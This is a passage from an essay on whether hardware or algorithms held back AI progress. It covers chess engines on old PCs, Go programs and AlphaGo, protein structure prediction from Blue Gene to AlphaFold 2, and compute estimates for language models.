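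### A modern program on a 1994 PC

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested whether a better program could have won without a supercomputer. It used Stockfish 8, a strong free program from 2016 that uses search and a hand-written evaluation function rather than a neural network. Hippke imitated slower machines by limiting the number of positions Stockfish could examine. He rated each speed using about 10,000 games against slower copies of Stockfish and against older programs, and used published benchmarks to match the speeds to real processors.

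| Speed (MIPS) | Slowdown | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 139,814 | None | 3407 |
| 17,476 | 8 times | 3318 |
| 1,092 | 128 times | 3181 |
| 273 | 512 times | 3051 |
| 68 | 2,048 times | 2831 |
| 17 | 8,192 times | 2470 |
| 4.3 | 32,768 times | 1910 |

At 68 MIPS, Stockfish still played at about Kasparov's level. Intel's 100 MHz 486DX4 processor, released in 1994, reached about 70 MIPS. An ordinary desktop computer running Stockfish could therefore have challenged Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him. Stockfish examines about 6,000 positions per second on a PC of roughly that speed, about a twenty-thousandth of Deep Blue's average.

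Halving a computer's speed weakens Stockfish much more when the computer is already slow. In Hippke's data, halving the speed of the fastest machine lowers Stockfish's rating by only 32 points, but the last halving, to 4.3 MIPS, lowers it by 309. On computers from the 1970s, even a very good program would have played at the level of an ordinary club player.

The experiment's main weakness is that it gave Stockfish 1 gigabyte of memory throughout, which was almost unheard of on a 486. Chess programs use memory to store positions they have already analysed, so they don't have to repeat the work when a different order of moves reaches the same position. Hippke replies that extra memory adds only a little strength and shifts the date by less than a year. Old processors also run Stockfish about half as fast as their MIPS ratings suggest. At 34 MIPS, Stockfish's chess rating drops to 2671, the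 level of a strong grandmaster but not a champion. Correcting for the slower speed would move the date from 1994 to about 1995 or 1996, and a supercomputer would still not be needed.

Later history also supports the result. AI Impacts reports that chess programs on ordinary computers overtook the highest human rating in 2006. By 2009, a phone with a 528 MHz processor could play at grandmaster level, according to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*.

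This doesn't mean that programmers in 1994 could have written Stockfish. Its strength comes from many small improvements, and its developers test changes by playing very large numbers of games between versions. These tests need computing power, which was much scarcer in 1994. One of the most useful shortcuts, *null-move pruning*, was already known. The program tests a line by giving the opponent two moves in a row, and if its own position is still good, it stops searching that line. Campbell and colleagues considered the method for Deep Blue but left it out of the chips because early research hadn't produced enough evidence that it was worth including.

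### Old programs on modern computers

The reverse experiment, running an old program on new hardware, is harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) played Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a modern version of Stockfish on the same modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. This shows that Rebel was much weaker but not by how much, since a program that loses every game could be 1,000 or 2,000 rating points behind.

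Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish that were closer in strength, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about 8 times as fast, which raised the older version's strength by 189 rating points. On equal hardware, the newer version was 379 points stronger on an independent rating list, or 631 points stronger in games between versions of Stockfish, which tend to exaggerate differences.

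Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress and software 50 to 70 percent. This probably still overstates hardware's share. Both versions ran on equal hardware, so the 379 points came from software alone, and faster processors added another 189. Hardware therefore provided 189 of 568 points, or one third, and less than a quarter on the other scale. The ratios in computing power give a similar result. Software contributed a factor of 32, or five doublings, and hardware a factor of 8, or three doublings, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings.

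These games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the split between hardware and software might differ at tournament speed. The result also covers a period when programs were already far stronger than any human. Thompson and colleagues attribute most of the progress since 1957 to hardware. Both results can be roughly right if software became more important after processors grew fast.

### Whether newer programs are better or just suit bigger computers

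A new program may beat an old one because it plays better on any computer, or because its designers tuned it for computers that were not available when the old one was written. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two measurements to separate these effects. The first is how little computing a new program needs to beat an old one on old hardware. This isolates improvements that would have been useful at the time. The second is how much extra computing an old program needs to match a new one on new hardware. This also includes the benefit of tuning for larger machines.

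By a rough estimate from Hippke's curve, Stockfish 8 could probably have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computing power that the winner, Fritz, used. Newer chess programs are therefore much better than older ones, even on old machines that their designers no longer target.

There is also good evidence of tuning, since Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrinks on the slowest machines. Modern programs rely on large tables in memory and on many processor cores, and Stockfish versions since 2020 use a small neural network that needs more memory than a typical 1997 PC had. Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network throughout, and found that it needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a slow processor. Fichte and colleagues found a similar effect in programs for logical formulas.

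Nobody has made the second measurement over a long period, because an old program needs an impractical amount of time to draw even one game. The size of the tuning effect is therefore uncertain. But a fiftyfold saving on old hardware is enough to show that Deep Blue's designers needed special chips because of the methods they had in 1997. Hsu called search speed a necessary condition in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. He was right about every program that existed then, but hardware from the mid-1990s would have been adequate for the programs of 2016.

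### Why the chess method failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. After each player has made one move, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000. A Go player typically has around 250 moves to choose from. Even with ideal alpha-beta pruning, each additional ply (one player's move) multiplies the work by about 16 in Go, compared with about 6 in chess. Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes. At these rates, that many positions would be enough to search about 13 ply ahead in chess, but between 8 and 9 in Go.

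Searching eight ply ahead in Go would still have been useful if programs could have judged the final positions. Counting the pieces in chess gives a fair idea of who is winning, but Go stones are all alike, and a large group may be worthless because the opponent can capture it many moves later. Programmers had no simple formula for evaluating a Go position, so searching deeper mostly produced more positions that the program couldn't score.

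Forecasts about Go varied even more than those about chess. Thompson and colleagues quote the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* reports that in 2007 Hsu proposed using Deep Blue's approach for Go and expected a machine of champion strength within ten years.

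### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 programmers found a way to do without an evaluation function. *Monte Carlo tree search* judges a position by playing it out at random, many times over:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves that have worked best so far, but sometimes tries moves it has rarely examined.
2. When it reaches a new position, it adds that position to its tree.
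3. It plays random moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. It records the winner at every position along the path, and starts again.

After thousands of repetitions, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The method needs no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, because the rules determine who won a finished game. It also concentrates on promising moves instead of searching all of them to the same depth.

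Faster hardware helps this method by allowing more random games, but with diminishing returns. After 100 random games from a position, the estimated chance of winning has a typical error of about 5 percentage points. Reducing that to half a point takes 10,000 games. More games also can't correct the bias that comes from judging a position by random play.

Programs quickly reached advanced amateur level on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. In a 2009 game, also on a small board, a program put Chou, a leading professional, in serious trouble, according to a 2014 IEEE Spectrum article by the developers of the program Fuego. On the full board, the best programs remained at amateur level, although the computing power used for Go had been doubling about once a year since 1990.

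The statistics by Thompson and colleagues are consistent with methods mattering more in Go than in chess. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points, almost the same as in chess, but computing power accounted for only 49 percent of the variation in strength. Go programs with similar hardware often differed by hundreds of points. The 49 percent may even overstate the role of hardware, because the AlphaGo programs, which had the most hardware, also introduced a new method.

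### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, kept the tree search but added neural networks of the kind that had transformed image recognition in 2012. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes two kinds. A *policy network* suggests likely moves, which reduces the number of branches the program must explore. A *value network* estimates who will win, which provides the evaluation function that nobody had been able to write by hand. The networks learned first from the games of human experts and then by playing against themselves.

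In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) notes that experts had expected this to take at least another ten years. Hsu's forecast was right about the date but wrong about the method, since the winning program learned to judge positions instead of using brute force.

AlphaGo also used a great deal of hardware during play:

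| Program and opponent | Result | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997 | 3.5–2.5 | 30 processors, 480 chess chips |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, 2015 | 5–0 | 1,202 processors, 176 graphics chips |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero against the 2016 AlphaGo, 2017 | 100–0 | 4 TPUs |

A TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) is a chip that Google designed for neural networks. The figures for the Fan Hui match come from a summary of the AlphaGo paper. For the Lee match, Thompson and colleagues also count 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, and estimate that AlphaGo had at least 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. They had to guess how to compare very different chips, so that number is only a rough guide.

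### AlphaGo Zero and the cost of training

Most of that hardware soon proved unnecessary for playing. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee, with a twelfth as many TPUs. Its successors need even less hardware. According to a reply to Christiano's post, KataGo, a free program of the same type, can play at the level of a strong amateur on one ordinary processor core while looking at a single continuation per move, which is a level older programs can't reach even on a large cluster.

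Training was far more expensive. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and repeated a cycle that DeepMind (2017) describes. The program played against itself, adjusted its network to predict its own searched moves and the winners, and then used the improved network to play better games. In three days it played 4.9 million games, with 1,600 steps of tree search for each move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is

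4,900,000 games × 200 moves × 1,600 steps ≈ 1.6 trillion runs of the network.

Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so a single machine playing one game at a time would have needed about 12 years. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have had about 1,500 games in progress at once. Training on the games used less than 1 percent of the total computation, even if each of the roughly 1.4 billion positions processed in training took three times as much computation as one run of the network.

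AlphaGo Zero replaced human data with computation, and DeepMind soon applied the same approach to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level within 24 hours, starting from the rules alone. It used 5,000 TPUs to play its training games. Chess programs had been able to run on phones for years by then, but nobody had produced a champion without human chess knowledge.

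### When the hardware for Go was ready

Before 2006, faster computers alone would have done little for Go programs, which had no good way to use them. Monte Carlo tree search changed that, but the final step to champion strength came from learned networks, which required compute to train. The 2017 method alone would not have been enough for a laboratory in 1997 either. Running AlphaGo Zero's network once takes roughly 17 billion calculations, which implies about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP for its three days of training. A general-purpose computer running at 5 million MIPS, the equivalent of Deep Blue's speed, would have needed more than 150 years to complete that training.

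By 2012, however, a thousand of the $500 graphics cards that trained AlexNet could have done the same work in about six months at their peak speed, or perhaps a year or two in practice. A large company could have afforded that. Training on human games first, as the original AlphaGo did, might have reduced the computation further. The lack of an algorithm therefore held back computer Go for only the last few years of the period since Deep Blue. When the algorithm came, only an organisation with a great deal of hardware could use it.

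## Predicting the structure of proteins

After their programs beat the champions at chess and Go, IBM and DeepMind both worked on proteins. IBM planned a computer fast enough to simulate how a protein folds. DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the final shape, and in a blind test in 2020 most of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Reading the sequence is cheap, but measuring the shape can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports about 100,000 proteins with known structures and billions with known sequences. Since the sequence usually determines the shape, a computer should be able to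 work out the shape from the sequence.

### The estimate behind Blue Gene

In December 1999 IBM announced Blue Gene, a $100 million project to build a petaflop computer (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) within about five years. Its first task would be protein folding. Salon's *Blue Gene* (1999) describes the machine as 1,000 times as powerful as Deep Blue and 2 million times as powerful as a desktop PC. Computerworld reported that it would be 500 times as powerful as the fastest computers of the day, and quoted Arvind, a computer scientist at MIT, who thought IBM could build it but would need "brilliant engineering".

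The method is called *molecular dynamics*. A program calculates the forces between all the atoms of the protein and the surrounding water, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Meiron, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *High Performance Biocomputation*, a study by the JASON group of scientists for the US Department of Energy, show how to estimate the computation needed:

| Quantity | Estimate |
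|---|---|
| Time to simulate | 100 microseconds (10⁻⁴ seconds) |
| Length of one step | 10⁻¹⁵ seconds |
| Number of steps | 10¹¹ |
| Atoms of protein and water | 32,000 |
| Interactions between atoms per step | 10⁹ |
| Instructions per interaction | 1,000 |
| Total instructions | 10²³ |

The steps have to be this short because the atoms vibrate so quickly. Running at full speed, a petaflop computer would need 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, for a single run. Meiron and colleagues note that processors typically reach only 0.5 to 10 percent of their peak speed. At those rates, the run would take between 30 and 600 years.

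Some people nevertheless used Blue Gene's planned speed to predict whether it would succeed. *Protein structure prediction*, a university lecture from the time, describes the machine as "just powerful enough for the task if no unexpected complications arise".

A simulation is only as good as its *force field*, the set of formulas for the forces between atoms, and this was already a known complication. Meiron and colleagues wrote that force fields tuned on proteins made mostly of helices often needed changes for proteins made mostly of flat sheets. They concluded that a dedicated folding machine would be useful but "would not on its own break the field open". They also suspected that progress was slow because people who simulated molecules ignored the evidence from evolution.

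Blue Gene reached about a fifth of a petaflop by 2005. In 2007 IBM announced a successor, Blue Gene/P, that could run continuously at more than a petaflop. But according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, structure predictions improved only slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, and difficult proteins remained intractable. This is weak evidence against the hardware argument, because Blue Gene was not just for protein folding. Crease (2003), in *IBM gears up to gene challenge*, reports that IBM was also looking for users in climate research, finance and weapons research.

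### What Anton simulated

The supercomputer Anton is a better test. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, designed it specifically for molecular dynamics. An earlier landmark simulation had taken a cluster of 256 computers several months to cover one microsecond of the motion of a protein with 36 amino acids.

*How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen, 2011) describes simulations of 12 proteins with 10 to 80 amino acids each. Each run covered between 100 microseconds and 1 millisecond. Together the runs covered about 8 milliseconds, in which the proteins folded or unfolded more than 400 times. Eleven of the 12 proteins folded by themselves into the shapes found in experiments. The twelfth was unstable, so the team replaced it with a related protein, which did fold.

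A one-millisecond run is ten times as long as the run in the JASON estimate. Simulations on Anton showed that with enough computing power, physics alone can produce the right shape for a small protein. But the hardware wasn't enough by itself, since Lindorff-Larsen's team had also modified the force field to work for different kinds of protein.

The team also chose proteins that fold unusually fast, and it could compare its results with structures that were mostly already known. Many proteins are several times larger and take milliseconds or longer to fold, so finding an unknown structure with Anton would have taken a great deal of computing time.

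### How AlphaFold 2 uses evolution

John Jumper co-authored an earlier Anton paper, *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010). He later led DeepMind's work on AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the protein folds into it.

Its most important clue comes from evolution. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart in the chain. AlphaFold 2 uses this clue as follows:

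1. It searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up, so that matching positions stand in the same column.
2. It also looks for known structures of related proteins, which it can use as rough templates.
3. A neural network with 48 blocks refines two tables, one describing the aligned sequences and the other describing every pair of amino acids. Each block passes information between the tables. It also compares pairs in groups of three, because the distances between three points have to form a possible triangle.
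4. A second part of the network places each amino acid in space, then shifts and rotates it to fit the pair table.
5. The program feeds the result back through the network several times, and finally estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

In CASP, a competition held every two years, teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

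### Training compute compared with Blue Gene

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, using those released by the end of April 2018. Jumper and colleagues trained it on 128 TPU cores for about a week, and then for another four days on longer pieces of protein. Each chip has two cores, and Google Cloud's *TPU v3* gives its peak speed as 123 trillion FLOP per second. One training run therefore used at most

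64 chips × 123 trillion FLOP per second × 950,400 seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

At peak speed, a petaflop computer can do about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year, more than four times what the training run required, so it would finish the run in about three months. The Blue Gene of 2005 would have needed about 14 months.

DeepMind first trained a network to predict about 356,000 further structures and used the more reliable predictions as extra training examples. It then trained five final networks. If all six networks needed a full run, a petaflop computer would have taken about 17 months. This comparison is rough, because the TPU figure is for low-precision arithmetic and neither machine runs at its peak. It also leaves out the search for related sequences, which takes millions of processor hours for a full training set, according to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*.

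Even so, by the JASON estimate, simulating one protein folding once would take about 13 times as much computation as one of these training runs. Once trained, AlphaFold 2 can predict the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids in about a minute on a single graphics chip, not counting the database search.

### Retraining on fewer structures

Laboratories had spent decades measuring the structures that AlphaFold 2 learned from. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) stresses how much AlphaFold 2 depended on that work, so a shortage of measured structures might explain why nobody succeeded earlier.

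*OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) tested this by rebuilding AlphaFold 2 and retraining it on random samples of its training data. The paper scored the results from 0 to 1 by how well the predicted distances between amino acids matched the measured ones.

| Network | Protein chains used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold, all measured structures | About 132,000 | 0.83 |
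| OpenFold, 7.6 percent of them | 10,000 | Over 0.81 |
| OpenFold, 0.76 percent of them | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| First AlphaFold, 2018 | Over 100,000 | 0.62 |

OpenFold did almost as well when trained on a thirteenth of the structures. It still slightly outscored the first AlphaFold, which had won the 2018 competition, when trained on less than a hundredth. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the new design needed only about a hundredth as much data as the old one. That figure is rough because the first AlphaFold was scored on the competition's proteins and OpenFold on a different set.

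The variety of the training data mattered more than its quantity. When the team trained a network on only a tenth of the known types of fold, about 6,400 chains, it did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. But a network trained almost entirely on helices still scored 0.69 on a general test set.

The experiment has two limits. First, the team trained the reduced versions only briefly, while a fully trained OpenFold scores about 0.90. Nobody has shown that 10,000 chains are enough to reach that score, and the last improvements may need many more. Second, the reduced versions still received the full alignments of related sequences, which contain a lot of information about structure. Earlier programs had predicted some structures from such alignments without learning from any measured structures.

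OpenFold reaches about 90 percent of its final accuracy in the first 3 percent of its training time. This takes less than a day and a half on the team's cluster of 44 graphics chips, so a university group can now test a new design quickly, without a full training run. DeepMind's researchers had to find the original design before anyone knew that such short runs were enough.

### Sequence data and network design

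Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls sharply when it has fewer than about 30 aligned sequences from related proteins, while having more than about 100 improves it little. They also tested the system without two large databases that include sequences from soil and seawater, where researchers read the DNA of many organisms at once. Removing either database lowered the average score by less than 1 point out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

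These collections were fairly new. In 2004 a sample from the Sargasso Sea was remarkable because it contained more than a million new protein sequences. One of AlphaFold 2's databases was built from 2.4 billion, most of them collected by 2017. With only the sequences available in 2004, AlphaFold 2 would probably have worked well for large, well-studied protein families and failed for many others.

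Later networks show that computation can partly replace both the alignments and the special design. ESMFold replaces the alignment with a *protein language model*, which learns patterns from huge numbers of separate sequences. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes SimpleFold, a network from Apple that also uses no alignments and has a simpler design than AlphaFold. This approach tends to need more training compute. The research group Epoch AI finds that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much as the largest specialised networks. AlphaFold 2's design therefore made accurate prediction practical earlier, but other designs may also have been able to work.

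### What simulation can still explain

Supporters of simulation can fairly reply that AlphaFold 2 solved a different problem. Meiron and colleagues had distinguished predicting a protein's final shape from explaining how the protein reaches it. The path matters in diseases where proteins get stuck in the wrong shape and clump together.

In Anton's simulations, the chain in most of the 12 proteins took on roughly its final layout early, and the parts formed in much the same order every time. In nine of the 11 proteins that the team could analyse this way, different folding paths shared more than 60 percent of their contacts at any given stage. Each of the other two had clearly different routes.

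Learned predictors do badly on such questions. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* reports that AlphaFold 2 classified the folding behaviour of proteins correctly only 61 percent of the time. AlphaFold 2 also struggles with proteins that switch between two quite different shapes. Bryant and Noé retrained its network without the alternative shapes. The new version, CFold, predicted 57 percent of those shapes correctly but consistently failed when the whole fold changed. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used CFold to test whether AlphaFold 2 had inferred such shapes or seen them in training. As their title suggests, some of its successes depended on the training set.

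So the lack of a faster successor to Anton might still limit research on how proteins move. But this doesn't vindicate the forecast that a petaflop would be enough to predict structures from physics alone.

### What held structure prediction back

The binding constraint between the 2018 and 2020 competitions was almost certainly network design. DeepMind took part in both, the archive of structures grew only modestly between them, and OpenFold's results suggest that the new design would have beaten the old one with far less data.

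It is harder to say how much earlier the new design could have worked. A thousand of the graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 could have done the arithmetic for one AlphaFold 2 training run in about two months at peak speed. But each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for each of DeepMind's TPU cores, so the network would not have fitted without major changes. Many of the sequences from soil and seawater were also not yet available. A well-funded laboratory that had the design in 2012 could probably have trained a smaller, less accurate version and matched the 2020 results a few years later.

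In 1999 the same laboratory would have had too little computing power, too few protein sequences and no suitable method, and Blue Gene would have supplied only the computing power. The hardware forecast was based on the computing power needed to simulate every step of folding, but a neural network could learn to predict the folded structure from evolutionary data with much less.

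## Language models

Language models are the strongest modern evidence that hardware determines how fast AI advances. These programs learn to continue a text, and companies have improved them largely by training bigger ones. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 followed a year later with a very similar design and 175 billion parameters, and could learn many new tasks from a few examples. Validation delayed language models much less than driverless cars, because a company can release a program that makes mistakes if people can check its output.

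### Scaling laws for text

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and learns to predict the next one. Its error is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. An error of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14 percent.

Researchers at OpenAI in 2020 and at DeepMind in 2022 found that this error falls predictably as the model and its training text grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use the DeepMind version:

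L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

Here L is the error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The last number is the lowest error a model can reach, as in the law for driving networks, because text is not perfectly predictable. A larger model shrinks only the first term and more text shrinks only the second, so neither can fully replace the other.

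Training compute depends on the same two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training triples the work, as with image networks, to about six operations per parameter.

A developer can use these two formulas to estimate, before a training run, how much a given amount of compute will reduce the error. Moravec had no such formula for robots. But these formulas predict only the average error, not which abilities a model will have at that error.

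### GPT-3 on a supercomputer of 2008

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the training compute was

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

In 2008 the fastest supercomputer reached one petaflop, or 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If it ran at 30 percent of that speed, training GPT-3 would have taken

3.15 × 10²³ / (0.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.05 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 33 years.

By this calculation, hardware ruled out training GPT-3 in 2008. If the fastest machines had doubled in speed every year, one of them could have trained it in three months by about 2015, five years before OpenAI did. But GPT-3's network design, the transformer, dates from 2017.

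If a better method reached the same error with a hundredth of the compute, the 2008 supercomputer would finish in four months. It would then be fast enough, and the missing input would be the method.

In the scaling law, GPT-3's term for model size is 0.06 and its term for text is 0.25, so GPT-3 was limited much more by its amount of text than by its number of parameters. According to the formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would reach the same error with a third of the compute. That would cut the 33 years to 11, but the developer would need four times as much text.

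### Estimates of steady yearly progress

Whether a hundredfold saving is realistic depends on how fast methods improve. In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and several co-authors compared hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had fallen nearly threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. At threefold a year, a hundredfold saving takes a little over four years.

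Epoch AI published a higher estimate in December 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked as follows:

1. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability.
2. They compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family. Models of one generation share the same training recipe, so the comparison shows how much capability extra compute buys.
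3. They attributed any further improvement in newer models to better methods.

The result was a sixfold saving per year, with a range from 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second step. The saving is fourfold using Llama 2 models alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 models.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes a guess that efficiency grows about tenfold a year if post-training, the refinement of a model after it has learned from text, is counted. It also gives a reason that rate is hard to believe. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so DeepSeek-V3 would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their designs are fairly similar.

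Some of the estimates also agree less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three figures of between three- and fourfold a year, and argues that they measure different things. One of them measures the cost of running models rather than training them. Laboratories with more compute also often have better methods, which makes it hard to separate the two in historical data.

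The 2024 and 2025 estimates share the more basic assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on a small machine as on a large one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the data to test this.

### Savings that grow with the machine

Gundlach and colleagues tested it by training small networks. They compared the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, with the LSTM, a leading type of recurrent network before 2017. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on every earlier one, and the network can process all the tokens of a training passage at once.

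The team first ran *ablations*, replacing one modern component of a small transformer at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same error. Each component reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so some of the improvements probably overlap. Including published estimates for several changes the team didn't test raised the total to only about 76, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000.

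The team then trained both kinds of network at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The part of the error above the floor fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. Halving that part of the error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. A transformer with the older components scaled almost as well as a modern one, so the later refinements help by roughly the same factor at any size.

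The balance between model size and text also matters more in larger training runs. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law implies that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text, while DeepMind's later law implies that both should grow about 3.2-fold. The OpenAI researchers got the balance wrong partly because they had studied small models, so larger experiments might have prevented the mistake.

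Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7 times |
| All other changes | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for about 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings, or 88 percent. But in a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress might amount to a factor of only 20. That is less than the factor of 32 that a decade of Moore's law provides, with chip performance doubling every two years.

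This makes algorithmic progress partly a result of larger machines. If developers invented nothing new and only trained ever larger transformers, their efficiency would still appear to rise by about 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM, because each larger run benefits more from the existing design. It would not rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Attributing the whole 63 percent to new ideas therefore overstates the contribution of software. But the larger machines would also have achieved much less with LSTMs, so the progress required both the hardware and the transformer.

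The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 100,000. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger, the total becomes 485 or 35,860. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers. The calculated saving from rebalancing also assumes that developers followed the 2020 law.

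The main conclusion is more secure than the number, because the same two changes made up most of the gain in every variant the team tried. Counting FLOP may even understate how much the transformer depends on hardware. The transformer won what Hooker calls the hardware lottery, because it can keep thousands of parallel processors busy during training, while a recurrent network must process tokens one at a time.

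### Better text

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, offers another explanation for the high estimates, that much of the apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models using combinations of the two and compared scores on ten fairly easy tests.

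At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. That is 3.6 doublings from text and 1.9 from recipes, so text provided about two-thirds of the gain. Patel and Han consider the two gains largely independent. Independent gains would have multiplied to a factor of 44, but the combined rate of 1.57 times a year compounds to only 15 over six years.

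The newer collections are larger and better selected. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest one starts from copies of the whole web, and its makers trained a program to pick out the text that improves a model most.

Data selection may help large models less. They can learn from mediocre text, and they need so much text that a developer using a heavily filtered collection would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. This works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that the recipes mattered little. Many of the improvements kept large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which allowed developers to use more chips.

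The choice between these estimates makes an enormous difference to the verdict on the supercomputer of 2008. The table applies each yearly rate to the six years after GPT-3:

| Estimate | Saving per year | Saving over six years | Time to match GPT-3 on the 2008 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 15 times | 2.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 86 times | 5 months |
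| The 2024 estimate | 3 times | 729 times | 17 days |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 47,000 times | 6 hours |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1 million times | 18 minutes |

The last two rows are hardly credible for a fixed old machine. The second is also too optimistic, because it includes savings that appear only as machines grow.

The controlled experiments allow a more careful estimate. Rebalancing would save a factor of 3. Patel and Han chose the best balance for every run, so their factor of 15 is an additional saving. Gundlach and colleagues attribute another factor of 2 to *mixture-of-experts* designs, in which only some of the parameters work on each token. Multiplying these factors gives 90, close to the hypothetical hundredfold. The real figure is probably lower, since savings tend to overlap and the factor of 15 comes from small models. With the methods of 2025, the fastest computer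 of 2008 could therefore perhaps have trained a model to match GPT-3 in several months to a few years. Its owners would also have needed hundreds of billions of tokens of well-chosen text, but the public collection of 2019 had only 9 billion.

### What it costs to find a better method

Nobody in 2008 had those methods, and finding them takes compute for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

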